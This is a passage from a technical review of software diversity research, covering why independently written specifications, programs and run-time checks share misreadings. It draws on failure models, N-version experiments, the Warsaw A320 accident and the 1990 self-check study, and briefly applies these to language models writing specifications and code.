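Littlewood and Miller's version shows how much the choice of authors could matter. Suppose the specification writer also finds ten clauses hard, but not the same ten as the programmer. Eighty clauses are then plain for both, and each of the other twenty is hard for only one of them:

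E[θA × θB] = (80 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.00108

If no clause is hard for both authors, the specification repeats only 1.8% of the code's misreadings, which is less than if their errors were independent. If five of the hard clauses are hard for both, the share is 22%. A large overlap is more likely than none, because a clause that is ambiguous to one reader will usually be ambiguous to others.

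The same formula applies when one language model writes the specification and the code in separate sessions. If the model reads a given clause the same way every time, its θ for that clause is either 0 or 1. Both numbers equal their own squares, so E[θ²] equals E[θ], and the specification repeats every misreading in the code even though the sessions shared no work. A model whose readings vary between sessions would repeat a smaller share of the code's misreadings.

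### Events that reach both authors

The models so far assume that nothing that happens during the project affects both authors. Salako and Strigini (2013) drop this assumption in *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* They allow for things that could turn out one way or another in a particular project and would affect both authors, such as a correction to the specification, a set of test cases or a change of deadline. The difficulty function already covers shared background, such as a common education or a favourite textbook.

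Such events can link the two versions' failures even on a single input. If version A fails on an input, this project's events probably made that input harder than usual, and version B went through the same events. The probability that both fail therefore gains another term:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + the average, over inputs, of the covariance that shared events cause

The shop owner's answers to questions can illustrate the new term. Suppose both authors ask about one of the ten hard clauses. Half the time the owner replies clearly, and each author's chance of misreading the clause falls to 10%. The other half the reply is muddled, and the chance rises to 90%. The average is still 50%. If the owner writes each author a separate reply, and each reply is clear or muddled independently of the other, both authors misread the clause 25% of the time, as before. If both receive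 the same reply, they both misread it (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 41%, of the time. If all ten hard clauses were like this, the specification would repeat about 70% of the code's misreadings instead of 43%.

Sharing the reply can still be the right choice. If each author would independently misread the clause 80% of the time without a reply, both would misread it 64% of the time, so even an unreliable shared reply helps. More generally, Salako and Strigini point out that correcting a specification removes one likely cause of faults from both versions, but may also spread one team's view of the problem to the other. They therefore reject the choice in Boeing's argument about the 777 between complete isolation and a single version. Some communication between the teams may produce better results than either.

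Some changes provably help. Two teams that work in the same way may share a random influence, such as one randomly generated set of test cases. If each team instead gets its own set, generated by the same method, a pair of versions will, on average, fail together no more often than before, and usually less often. For teams that work differently, the result holds if the influence affects both in the same direction, as a shorter deadline would.

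The comparison has to leave everything else unchanged. Dropping the shared tests would also remove a common influence, but both versions would then keep faults that the tests would have found. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, had already studied this trade-off: testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. The trade-off is a reason to test a specification and a program on examples chosen by different people, so that an example with a misunderstood answer can mislead only one author.

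Deliberately linking the teams' design choices can also reduce common failures. A manager might let one team choose an algorithm and then require the other to use a different one. The teams are no longer independent, since one team's choice limits the other's, but the manager hopes that the two versions will fail on different inputs.

### Forcing authors to differ

Engineers call this kind of measure forced diversity. Instead of just keeping teams apart, they require different languages, algorithms or test methods. The best argument for it is a short piece of algebra that goes back to Littlewood and Miller. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so

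E[θA × θB] ≤ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]) / 2

The left side is the chance that both versions fail if one team uses method A and the other uses method B. The right side is the average of that chance for two A teams and for two B teams. If a manager has no reason to think a pair of A versions would be better than a pair of B versions, using one of each is at least as good as either pair. Salako and Strigini proved that this remains true when the teams share random influences.

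The condition matters because if method B is much less reliable than A, an A version and a B version may fail together more often than two A versions would, even though they tend to fail on different inputs. Two methods that are each worse than A could also make the best pair if their weaknesses differ enough. Littlewood and colleagues add that managers seldom know the strengths of the available methods well enough to tell. The result also applies only to systems that work as long as one version is right. For majority votes among three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule, and in some examples mixing methods makes the vote less reliable.

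Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, defend forced diversity because it limits the worst outcome when nobody knows which method will turn out better, but they are much more sceptical of attempts to predict the size of the gain. In the 1986 data, pairs with one version from each university failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and about 64 times less often than a single version failed. People have quoted both kinds of ratio as if they would hold elsewhere. But if each version became 100 times more reliable, a pair would fail on about one in a billion inputs according to the first ratio, and about one in ten million according to the second. At least one of these predictions must be wrong, and there is no theory for determining which.

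The experiments that Bishop reviewed give little support to the popular practice of forcing diversity by using different programming languages. Strongly typed, highly structured languages led to fewer faults in general, but the choice of language had little to do with how many specification or design faults the versions shared. Under the model, a likely reason is that a new language changes how hard a task is to program but not how hard the requirement is to understand. To reduce shared misreadings, the two authors would have to differ in how they read the requirement.

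### Combining a proof with tests

Assessors of safety-critical software face the same problem when they combine different kinds of evidence. A British defence standard suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate arguments, one based on a proof that the program meets its specification and the other on statistical testing. The hope is that if one argument rests on a mistake, the other will still hold. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models how much confidence the second argument adds.

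The proof depends on a correct specification and the tests on a correct oracle. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, because both express somebody's understanding of what the system should do. Littlewood and Wright make the cautious assumptions that any program will pass verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle will never report a failure.

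One of their examples is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 imaginary projects. The specification is right in 800 of them. Of those 800 programs, 400 are perfect and pass verification, and the verifier rejects the other 400. In the 200 projects with a wrong specification, 40 programs are perfect and 160 are not, but all 200 pass. The claim to be supported is that the program fails on at most one input in a thousand, and about 59 of the 160 imperfect programs fail more often than that.

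Each of the 600 verified programs then runs on 4,602 test inputs, and the assessors accept it if they see no failure.

- If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong, every program passes. The claim is false for 59 of the 600, or 9.8%.
- If the oracle is right in all those cases, only about 29 of the 160 imperfect programs get through, and almost none of these is worse than the claim allows. The remaining doubt is 0.022%.

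In both cases, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and the assessors see the same evidence. The doubt differs by a factor of about 450 only because the oracle shares the specification's mistakes in one case and not in the other.

A successful proof can also raise the probability that the specification is wrong. In this count, 200 of 1,000 specifications were wrong before verification, but among the 600 programs that pass, 200 have a wrong specification, or a third. This follows from the assumption that a wrong specification accepts every program, which is true of a shared misreading or a very weak specification but not of every mistake. For example, a specification that says "65 or over" would reject a till that correctly starts the discount at 66. Littlewood and Wright in effect assume that verification cannot detect any error in the specification. That is sensible when the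 aim is to avoid accepting a dangerous system, but it understates what verification can do when two authors make different mistakes.

In a more encouraging example, the proof alone and the tests alone each leave a doubt of 12%, and together they leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%. Even the 4.5% depends on generous numbers. The text describes the errors in the specification and the oracle as positively linked, but under the printed probabilities the oracle is wrong less often when the specification is wrong (29% of cases) than when the specification is right (62%). With the overall chances of error unchanged, the same formula gives a doubt of about 7% if the two errors are independent. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the doubt is nearly 12%, so the second argument adds almost nothing.

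Passing tests can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright searched for such cases by computer and found one in which 17,921 tests without a failure cut confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. In that example, an oracle that cannot recognise failures explains such a long run of successes better than a reliable program does, so the chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce this result.

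### A program that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software, so it might plausibly be perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever cause it to fail.

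Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random input, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The plant is unprotected only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

No covariance appears, because perfection is a property of the whole system and does not vary from input to input. If pA and pB are known, A's failure on a hard input gives no information about whether B is perfect.

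Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from proof, because the specification behind a proof may be flawed. Using a verified program as B may therefore not avoid the correlated failures that Eckhardt and Lee predict, even though the result seems to offer a way to do so. To derive the formula, Littlewood and Rushby assume that the safety properties used to judge failure are "what they should have been", which rules out a shared misreading at that stage. They also recommend deriving these properties directly from the analysis of what could make the plant dangerous, because detailed requirements documents are often wrong.

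Misreadings come back when assessors have to estimate pA and pB. If they see A fail in testing, they may wonder whether its developers understood the requirements, and then they have to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into one extra probability, C. If the shared understanding is wrong, they assume that the system is certain to fail. The total is then approximately

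C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessors' own estimates for the two systems. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, borrowing from a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for common causes. If PA and PB are both 1 in 1,000, their product is 1 in a million, and C makes up more than 90% of the total. Making either system better would hardly change the result.

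The value of C is a judgement, not a measurement, and it applies to safety properties that engineers have examined at length before anyone writes code. A request typed to a coding agent usually hasn't been examined this way, so there is no reason to think a misunderstanding is nearly as unlikely there.

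## Experiments where the requirements document caused the common faults

Knight and Leveson removed most of the ambiguities from their specification before any student saw it, and they traced none of the common faults to the specification. Other N-version experiments began with rougher specifications. Bishop reports that in the early ones a significant proportion of the faults were similar, mainly because of gaps and ambiguities in the specification.

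### Why testing leaves these faults behind

In an experiment at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe (KFK), programmers wrote three reactor shutdown programs, each in a different language, from one specification. The researchers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of those 12. Of the 18 faults that remained, 10 came from the specification, so its share had risen from 12% to 56%.

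If a programmer understood the specification but typed the wrong variable, a test that runs the faulty line will usually expose the error. A gap in the specification is harder to test for, because a tester working from the same document has no reason to try a case it leaves out. If the wording is ambiguous, the tester may misread it the same way the programmer did, and the faulty code will then pass the test. Programmers who test their own work are especially unlikely to notice a misreading, because they expect the results they programmed.

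A falling number of faults is therefore poor evidence that misreadings are disappearing. The faults that survive are also ones that different programmers easily make. In 10 cases at Karlsruhe, two of the three programs had the same fault. Bishop cites these cases as an example of the wrong choices that incomplete and ambiguous specifications lead to.

### Three readings of one requirement

In *PODS*, Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986) describe an experiment that imitated normal industrial development. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a reactor when its power rises too high. After each team had tested its own work, the researchers ran the versions on the same inputs and investigated every difference, a method called back-to-back testing.

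The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. According to Bishop's later review, every fault the comparison found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements specification, and none was a design fault. Five of the faults each occurred in only one version, and two occurred in two versions.

In all seven cases at least one team had read the passage correctly, so the programs disagreed and the disagreements were investigated. A majority vote would have done worse. It would have outvoted the five faults that appeared in only one program, but on the other two it would have chosen the wrong answer whenever both faulty programs gave it. If all three teams had misread a passage in the same way, neither method would have revealed the fault.

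The seven known faults allow a rough estimate of how many such cases there were. Suppose that each team has the same chance θ of misreading an ambiguous passage, and that each passage has only one wrong reading. Then

P(one team misreads it) = 3θ(1 − θ)²

P(two teams misread it) = 3θ²(1 − θ)

P(all three misread it) = θ³

Dividing the second probability by the first gives θ/(1 − θ). In PODS, two faults were in two versions and five were in one, a ratio of 2/5, so θ is 2/7. Dividing the third probability by the second gives θ/(3(1 − θ)), or 2/15, so the expected number of faults in all three versions is 2 × 2/15, or about 0.27. On these assumptions, the comparison probably missed no faults. But some passages are much harder than others. If 90% of readers misread a passage, all three teams misread it 73% of the time, and comparing their versions then reveals no fault.

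In a later re-run of PODS, researchers relied on back-to-back testing to find the faults, and it exposed 31 of 33. They found the other two by comparing their finished programs, which they called "silver", with the original ones, which everyone had considered perfect. One was a small calculation error within the permitted tolerance. The other might not have been a fault, because the program followed a quite reasonable interpretation of the specification.

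The comparison also showed that the original "perfect" programs shared a fault, which came from an incorrect acceptance test. If the test's expected answer is wrong, every program that passes is wrong in the same way, and comparing those programs with each other cannot reveal the mistake. Salako and Strigini's model allows for one set of test cases influencing several teams in this way. Giving each team different inputs would not help if the same faulty oracle supplied all the expected answers.

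### Twenty programs for NASA

NASA sponsored a much larger experiment in 1985, in which 20 pairs of graduate students at four universities each wrote a version of the same program. Knight (1986), in *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software*, explains that the organisers used several universities partly because they hoped programmers with different backgrounds would make fewer correlated errors. But all the teams received the same finished requirements specification and did no requirements analysis of their own. The program had to calculate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, even when some of them failed.

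*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing found 61 distinct faults. Seven were common faults, one of which affected as many as 14 programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. Only two were difficult to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. For one of these two, the number of programs that gave the same wrong answer varied with the inputs and test conditions, so two programs with that fault might agree on one set of tests and disagree on another.

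Comparing the programs in pairs could have eliminated about 90% of all faults. Comparing five at a time could have detected four of the seven common ones. Larger groups help because they are more likely to include a program without the fault. If 14 of 20 programs give the same wrong answer, two programs chosen at random will both give it 48% of the time, and five will all give it 13% of the time. The study also concluded that a more formal specification, stricter testing of each program and better measures of test quality could have prevented most of the common faults, and perhaps all of them.

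The common faults greatly reduced the benefit of voting. Bishop reports that for one in ten groups of three programs, a majority vote reduced the failure rate by 20% or less compared with a single program.

*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* compared two ways of using the same 20 programs: voting, and running one program, checking its result, and running another only if the result fails the check. The second method improved reliability more than voting did, provided that errors in the checks were independent of errors in the programs. A check written from the same ambiguous sentence as the program would not meet that condition.

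### The same task with a corrected specification

In 2002, 34 teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for NASA's task from a corrected version of the specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, compared the two experiments. (Lyu was one of the critics to whom Knight and Leveson had replied.)

| | NASA, 1985 | Hong Kong, 2002 |
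|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 pairs of graduate students | 34 groups of four undergraduates |
| Specification | First version, with errors and ambiguities | Corrected version |
| Language | Pascal | C |
| Inputs in the final test | 920,746 | 100,000 |
| Failures shared by two programs | 21,173 | 57 |
| Failures shared by three or more | 372 | 0 |

Two programs failed together on about 2.3% of the inputs in the NASA data and 0.06% in the Hong Kong data. All 57 shared failures in the Hong Kong data involved one poor program, whose programmers had hard-coded a result for a particular test case instead of calculating it.

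The corrected specification does not explain all of the improvement. Cai and colleagues also mention better programming courses and a more orderly process. In the NASA data, more than half of the failures came from a single slip in setting a variable's starting value, not from a misreading of the specification.

Some of the old mistakes recurred despite the correction, the 17 years between the experiments and the change of country and language. The program was supposed to keep only the last 12 binary digits of each sensor reading, but 11 of the 20 NASA teams and four of the 34 Hong Kong teams didn't do this. In both experiments, the part that controls the cockpit display produced common faults more often than any other, although the specification described it clearly. In Hong Kong, 13 teams made the same kind of mistake in setting the display mode. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers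 paid this part little attention because it looked easy.

Correcting a document can therefore make misreadings rarer, but people may still make mistakes in the same places. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, some of the difficulty comes from the task and depends little on who is doing it. Looking for unclear sentences is not enough to find these places, since the display rules were clear.

### Asking the author of the specification

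Another way to remove ambiguities is to let programmers ask about them. The UCLA flight-control experiment had a formal procedure in which teams sent their questions to a coordinator. If a question revealed a problem in the specification, the coordinator sent a correction to every team and later checked that each team had acted on it.

Bishop reports that only two of the 93 faults in that experiment were common faults related to the specification. One came from illegible text, and the other from a failure to act on a specification change. These seem to be the two pairs of identical faults that the UCLA researchers reported. One pair was among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, and the other was among the five that testing uncovered afterwards. Knight and Leveson pointed out that identical faults were much more common in the later group, which is what one would expect from the Karlsruhe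 results.

The UCLA group changed the procedure to prevent both problems. In the next experiment, which the University of Iowa ran with the aerospace company Rockwell, nobody found any specification-related faults after acceptance testing. The new procedure may not be the only reason, because the acceptance tests were also far more extensive than in earlier experiments. But testing alone is unlikely to explain the result, since acceptance testing at Karlsruhe had removed only two of the twelve faults of this kind.

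The procedure works only if the specification is already fairly good. The NASA teams asked an average of 150 questions each, or about 3,000 in all, and overloaded their coordinator. The Iowa teams asked an average of 11.

People also ask about an ambiguity only if they notice it. A programmer who reads "over 65" as "65 or over" and never thinks of the other meaning has nothing to ask. Having many teams helps, because when one team asks, every team gets the answer. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of noticing an ambiguous sentence. With 15 teams, the chance that at least one of them asks is 79%. With only a specification writer and a programmer, it is 19%.

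The UCLA specification may also have been harder to misread, because it prescribed many of the algorithms. But if a specification prescribes something wrong, every team that follows it will program the same fault.

### Writing the specification twice

All the programs in these experiments could inherit a mistake from a shared document. Some researchers tried to avoid this by using several specifications.

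John Kelly and Avizienis had programmers write 18 programs from three specifications, one in English, one in a structured design language called PDL and one in a formal language called OBJ. The programs still contained 21 related faults. A single program failed on 27% of the test inputs on average, compared with 20% for a group of three with voting. Programs that fail this often gain little from voting even if they fail independently. If each had failed independently on 27% of inputs, groups of three would still have failed on about 18%. The small gain therefore does not prove that the three specifications made the programs fail together.

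Because one person wrote all three specifications, any misunderstanding of the program's purpose would probably have appeared in all of them. Similarly, if a language model reads a request once and then writes both a Dafny contract and a Python program, any misunderstanding of the request will probably appear in both. The two texts look very different because they use different notations, not because the model read the request a second time.

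Bishop found that relatively formal notations reduced the faults that came from incomplete or ambiguous specifications. Someone writing a specification who has to choose between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" may realise that the owner's sentence does not settle the matter, and ask. If the writer chooses without asking, the specification may be wrong even though it is no longer ambiguous.

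According to Knight and Leveson, C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues started with two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that the two were consistent. They could then repair any faults this exposed before anyone wrote the programs. The comparison takes place at the stage where misreadings arise, so programming mistakes cannot affect its results.

The earlier example with 100 clauses shows what such a comparison might achieve. Two separate authors each misread 5.9 clauses on average, and they share about 2.5 of these misreadings. Comparing their specifications exposes the rest, and the owner can settle each disagreement. But the 2.5 shared misreadings stay in the agreed specification, and programs that implement it correctly will contain all of them. Agreement between those programs is no further evidence that the misread clauses are right. Ramamoorthy's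 project was nevertheless one of the two in which researchers accepted outputs as correct whenever the two programs agreed.

Bishop doubted that projects should routinely write several specifications, because the specifications might not be equivalent. Two programs could then disagree even though each correctly followed its own specification. Bishop thought that in practice a project would use a single good specification method unless it could prove that the different specifications were equivalent. However, differences between specifications are useful for discovering misreadings, as long as somebody resolves them before programming starts.

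### Conformity to the wrong specification

None of these methods helps when everyone follows a clear specification that does not describe what the system needs to do. An accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 illustrates the problem. Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an embankment, and a pilot and a passenger died.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the conditions for operating two of the aircraft's braking devices. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing, and thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous if they operate at the wrong time in the air, so the aircraft must detect that it has landed. The spoilers could extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing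 gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The pilots had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and were flying about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind and banked right to counteract the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left one did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and only then could the spoilers and reversers operate. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft was still travelling at 72 knots when it left the runway.

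The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable and that the pilots had no way to override the conditions. Judging by these findings, the braking logic worked as its designers had specified. The devices were meant to be available once the aircraft had landed, but the specified conditions could remain unmet for several seconds after the first wheels touched the runway. Separately written programs that correctly followed those conditions would all have waited the same nine seconds, and their agreement would have been no evidence that the conditions were adequate.

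The accident had causes besides faulty requirements. In the copy of its findings published by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the commission attributes the accident to incorrect decisions and actions by the crew, who could still have abandoned the landing. It says the design of the braking systems also affected the crew's actions, as did insufficient information in the operations manual about landing distances at higher speeds.

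A more formal specification would not necessarily have helped. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps in the description. But an engineer cannot determine from any notation whether a load of 6,300 kg on each side is a suitable sign of landing, because that depends on how aircraft land in bad weather.

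Bishop accepts that N-version programming can improve a specification, because several teams study it closely. The teams are likely to find inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions, but not a clearly stated requirement that is wrong. Relying too heavily on diverse software may therefore produce only "high conformity to the wrong specification".

Bishop therefore suggests diversity at a higher level, with protective systems that work in different ways. For example, one system might shut down a reactor when its power rises too high, and another when its coolant becomes too hot. If engineers have chosen the wrong power limit, the temperature system may still prevent an accident, but a second program with the same power limit could not.

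Different systems can still fail together if they depend on the same condition. The A320's spoilers had two alternative ways to detect a landing, the load on the shock absorbers and the speed of the wheels. But both required the left and right landing gear to be firmly on the runway, so neither detected the landing while only the right gear was.

Bishop considers N-version programming a viable option where no such alternative exists and the requirements are well established, as in railway signalling. Railway engineers know in detail which signals and points must never be set together, so the main remaining risk is that a program fails to follow the rules.

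## The 1990 study of checks written from a specification

The N-version experiments compared programs with other programs. A specification is written in a different form from a program, so it may avoid some mistakes that two programs share. The closest experiment with human programmers to checking a program against separately written properties is reported in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990). In it, 24 graduate students wrote run-time checks, which are pieces of code added to a program to test a condition while it runs and raise an alarm if the condition is false.

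A run-time check does the work of one clause in a formal specification. Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, gives the example of a function that takes a whole number x and returns its square root y, rounded down. The main check is

y² ≤ x < (y + 1)²

If x is 10, y must be 3, because 10 lies between 9 and 16, the squares of 3 and 4. The check does not compute the 3, so it cannot repeat a mistake in the method for finding it. According to Rosenblum, an effective check specifies an important property without repeating the code, though some programmers think that writing checks means writing the program twice.

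The launch interceptor task has fewer convenient properties of this kind. Checking whether three radar points form a large enough triangle requires calculating the area again, and the second calculation can also be wrong.

### What the checks caught

The researchers paid each participant for 40 hours of work. Working alone, the participants first wrote a total of 477 checks from the launch interceptor specification without seeing any program. Each then received one of eight programs from the 1986 experiment, read its code and added checks to it. Three people worked separately on each program. The eight programs contained 20 known faults.

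Only 34 checks caught a real error, and only 4 of those were written from the specification alone. The programs were mostly correct, so most checks tested calculations that never went wrong, and the other 473 specification checks need not each have missed an error. The number of faults found is a better measure. Together, the checks found 12 of the 20 faults, with three people writing checks for each program. The participants differed greatly in how well they wrote checks, and some potentially useful checks caught nothing because participants had put them in the wrong place.

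Adding the checks also introduced new faults into the programs, and many checks raised false alarms. Some false alarms are hard to avoid even when the program and the check are both correct. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that programs which compare numbers of limited precision cannot be guaranteed to reach the same decisions. For example, if two points are exactly 5 units apart and the programs test whether the distance is more than 5, one correct method might give 4.99999 and another 5.00001, so the two would disagree. Rounding to one decimal place would fix this case, but 5.04999 and 5.05001 would then lead to different decisions because they round to 5.0 and 5.1. When a check raises an alarm, someone therefore has to find out whether the program is wrong, the check is wrong, or neither is.

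### Checks that shared the program's mistakes

One participant rewrote the whole program, deliberately using a different algorithm, and compared the two programs' results. The original failed 80 times when the researchers ran it, and the comparison caught 13 of these failures. In the other 67, both programs gave the same wrong answer.

The comparison thus caught 16% of the failures, against about 98% for an average pair of the 1986 versions. In Knight's progress report, he and Susan Brilliant add that faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare in the 1986 programs. More often, two faults caused the same wrong result on some inputs and separate failures on others. The rewritten program is therefore an extreme case, but it shows how little a different algorithm may help. If the programmer has the wrong idea of what to calculate, two good algorithms for calculating it will give the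 same wrong result.

True-or-false outputs also made agreement easier, because they have only one wrong value. The participant had the original code to read, so we can't tell from the results whether they repeated a mistake they had seen there or one they would have made anyway.

Another participant wrote a check that contained the same fault as the code. It would probably have accepted the program's wrong results if both had done the arithmetic in the same order. Because the order differed, a rounding difference caused the check to report an error. Rounding differences usually cause false alarms, but this one happened to expose a real fault.

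### Faults that 28 programs had missed

The checks also found six previously unknown faults. The researchers had missed these faults earlier when they compared 28 versions, the 27 student programs and the gold program, on a million inputs. Leveson and colleagues explain that the checks could examine a program's internal state (the intermediate values it calculates), whereas the comparison examined only final results. Comparing internal states between versions would not work, because programs with different designs calculate different intermediate values.

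The launch condition on triangle areas shows how an internal error can escape a comparison. A program can calculate the area from the lengths of the sides, a, b and c, using Heron's formula:

s = (a + b + c) / 2

area = √(s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c))

The formula is exact, but a computer rounds the numbers it calculates. If the three points lie almost on a straight line, the longest side is nearly as long as the other two together, so s is almost equal to it. Subtracting the longest side from s then leaves a number so small that rounding can easily make it meaningless.

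Take the points (−40, 0), (0, 0) and (40, 0.1), and suppose that the computer rounds every step to six significant digits. The sides come out as 40.0000, 40.0001 and 80.0001. Their sum rounds to 160.000, so s is 80.0000, and subtracting the longest side gives −0.0001. The product under the root is then about −12.8, which has no real square root. A program that replaces negative products with zero would report an area of 0, although the true area is 2. (Most computers keep more digits, so the same trouble arises only with flatter triangles.)

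If the condition requires an area above 5, the faulty program correctly returns "no", and so does every other program. If it requires an area above 1 and another triangle in the data has an area of 50, they all return "yes". This is the masking that Bishop described. The error reaches the output only if no other triangle is large enough and the required area is less than 2. Even then, a second program that uses Heron's formula may make the same error.

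A check that the product is never negative would raise an alarm in all these cases. So would a check that calculates the area from the points' coordinates:

area = |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)| / 2

For these points, the formula gives 4/2, or 2, without subtracting nearly equal lengths. A second program could use the same formula, but it would still output only "yes" or "no", so comparing the outputs would usually not reveal the difference between 0 and 2.

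Looking inside the program matters most during testing, because tests can miss the rare inputs where an internal error changes the answer. A proof covers every input, so a verifier could find this fault by checking only the final result, provided it had a specification that defines the area correctly and an accurate description of the computer's rounding.

### Different methods, different faults

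Leveson and colleagues compared the checks with voting among several versions. Each method found 18 faults, but only 10 were the same, so together they found 26 faults, 44% more than either found alone. This count leaves out any fault that both methods missed, and they are most likely to miss a mistake shared by the check writers and all the programmers.

Paul Ammann and Knight tried a check that needs no second author. Knight reports that they took inputs on which some of the 1986 programs failed, moved every radar point slightly and ran the same program again. The specification of a real radar system would allow for small errors in position, so the result from the moved points would still be acceptable. Moving the points eliminated the failures from four of the seven faults they studied. With a displacement of 0.1 units and up to three attempts, failures from the other three faults fell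 to 3%, 7% and 75% of their original number. These figures assume that something else can recognise each failure perfectly.

Moving the inputs helps when a fault affects only a small region, as a rounding error usually does. It would not help if a programmer had misunderstood a condition throughout, because the program would make the same error at the new points.

In *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) then compared more methods on eight versions of a different program: run-time checks, voting, testing, automated analysis of how data flows through the code, and code reading. Their code readers worked out what each small piece of uncommented code did and combined these findings into a description of the whole program. Comparing such a description with the specification can expose a difference. According to the thesis *An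 experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, most of the faults were each detected by only one of the five methods. The thesis also warns that voting is no substitute for testing, because voting among untested programs may not improve their results enough.

### Whether the check writer should see the code

In the 1990 study, people who had read the program wrote 30 of the 34 successful checks. This is awkward for anyone who wants a specification to be independent of the code, since hiding the code is the obvious way to prevent copied errors.

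Reading the code shows where a mistake is likely. Someone who has only the specification can write a check on the area of a triangle, but has no reason to check the sign of a product in Heron's formula. Someone reading the code may also notice a suspicious line and write a check for it, in which case the check confirms a fault the reader already suspected.

Some participants' checks called the faulty code. If a check uses the program's own area function to calculate the expected area, it copies any error in that function into the expected value. Language models can also be misled when they write tests after seeing faulty code.

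The study's order of work is a partial solution, because participants had to interpret the specification before they saw how a programmer had interpreted it. They could then use the code to decide where to put a check and still take the correct answer from the specification. For the triangle, that means finding the line that calculates the area, then working out the area from the coordinates without calling the function on that line.

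The order of the stages also makes the benefit of reading the code harder to measure. Everyone wrote the specification checks first, so they had more practice and knew the task better by the time they read a program. No group spent the second stage writing more checks without the code. Some of the difference between 4 and 30 may come from experience, although the checks on internal values could hardly have come from experience alone.

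### How far the results apply to full specifications

The participants wrote partial checks in a working week. A full formal specification would have to define all the results, so it might catch failures that their checks did not cover. It would also give its author more opportunities to repeat a programmer's mistake.

Writing a complete property is harder than it looks. In Rosenblum's sorting example, the description in words requires each number in the result to be less than the next, which rules out duplicates, but the printed check uses "less than or equal to". The check also requires every number in the input to appear somewhere in the result. It is a weak specification because it does not count how many times each number appears. Given 1, 1, 2, a faulty program could return 1, 2, 2 and pass. The stricter wording would have rejected this result, but it would also have rejected the correctly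 sorted list.

The 1990 study also covered only one task, and its specification already included the clarifications made for the 1986 experiment. It provides more evidence about slips and misconceptions than about misread requirements.

Later, much larger studies used programs submitted to an online programming contest. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, found that checks helped unreliable programs most. For more reliable programs, checks helped little compared with running a second version. Van der Meulen's 2008 thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on a collection of more than 2.5 million programs written for over 1,500 problems. It found that using two versions made undetected failures about 100 times rarer on average for reliable programs, while run-time checks gave a much smaller and less consistent improvement.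 Unlike the 2005 paper, the thesis found that checks helped reliable programs as much as unreliable ones. It also found that the checks did negligible harm, whereas the 1990 participants had introduced new faults.

These results look less favourable to checks than the equal scores of 1990, but the two studies used different measures. Leveson and colleagues counted faults, so a fault that caused one failure counted as much as one that caused a thousand, whereas Van der Meulen measured how often failures went undetected. The contest programs were also small, and programmers could resubmit them until the website accepted their answers, which is not how most software is debugged.

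How people chose the checks probably matters as well. Van der Meulen describes it as "fairly random" whether a check matches the faults that programmers made. The contest studies tried the same checks on thousands of programs, whereas the 1990 participants could read one program and aim their checks at its weak points. Four of the 477 checks written without seeing the code succeeded, which is closer to what the contest studies found.

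## Programs written by language models from one specification

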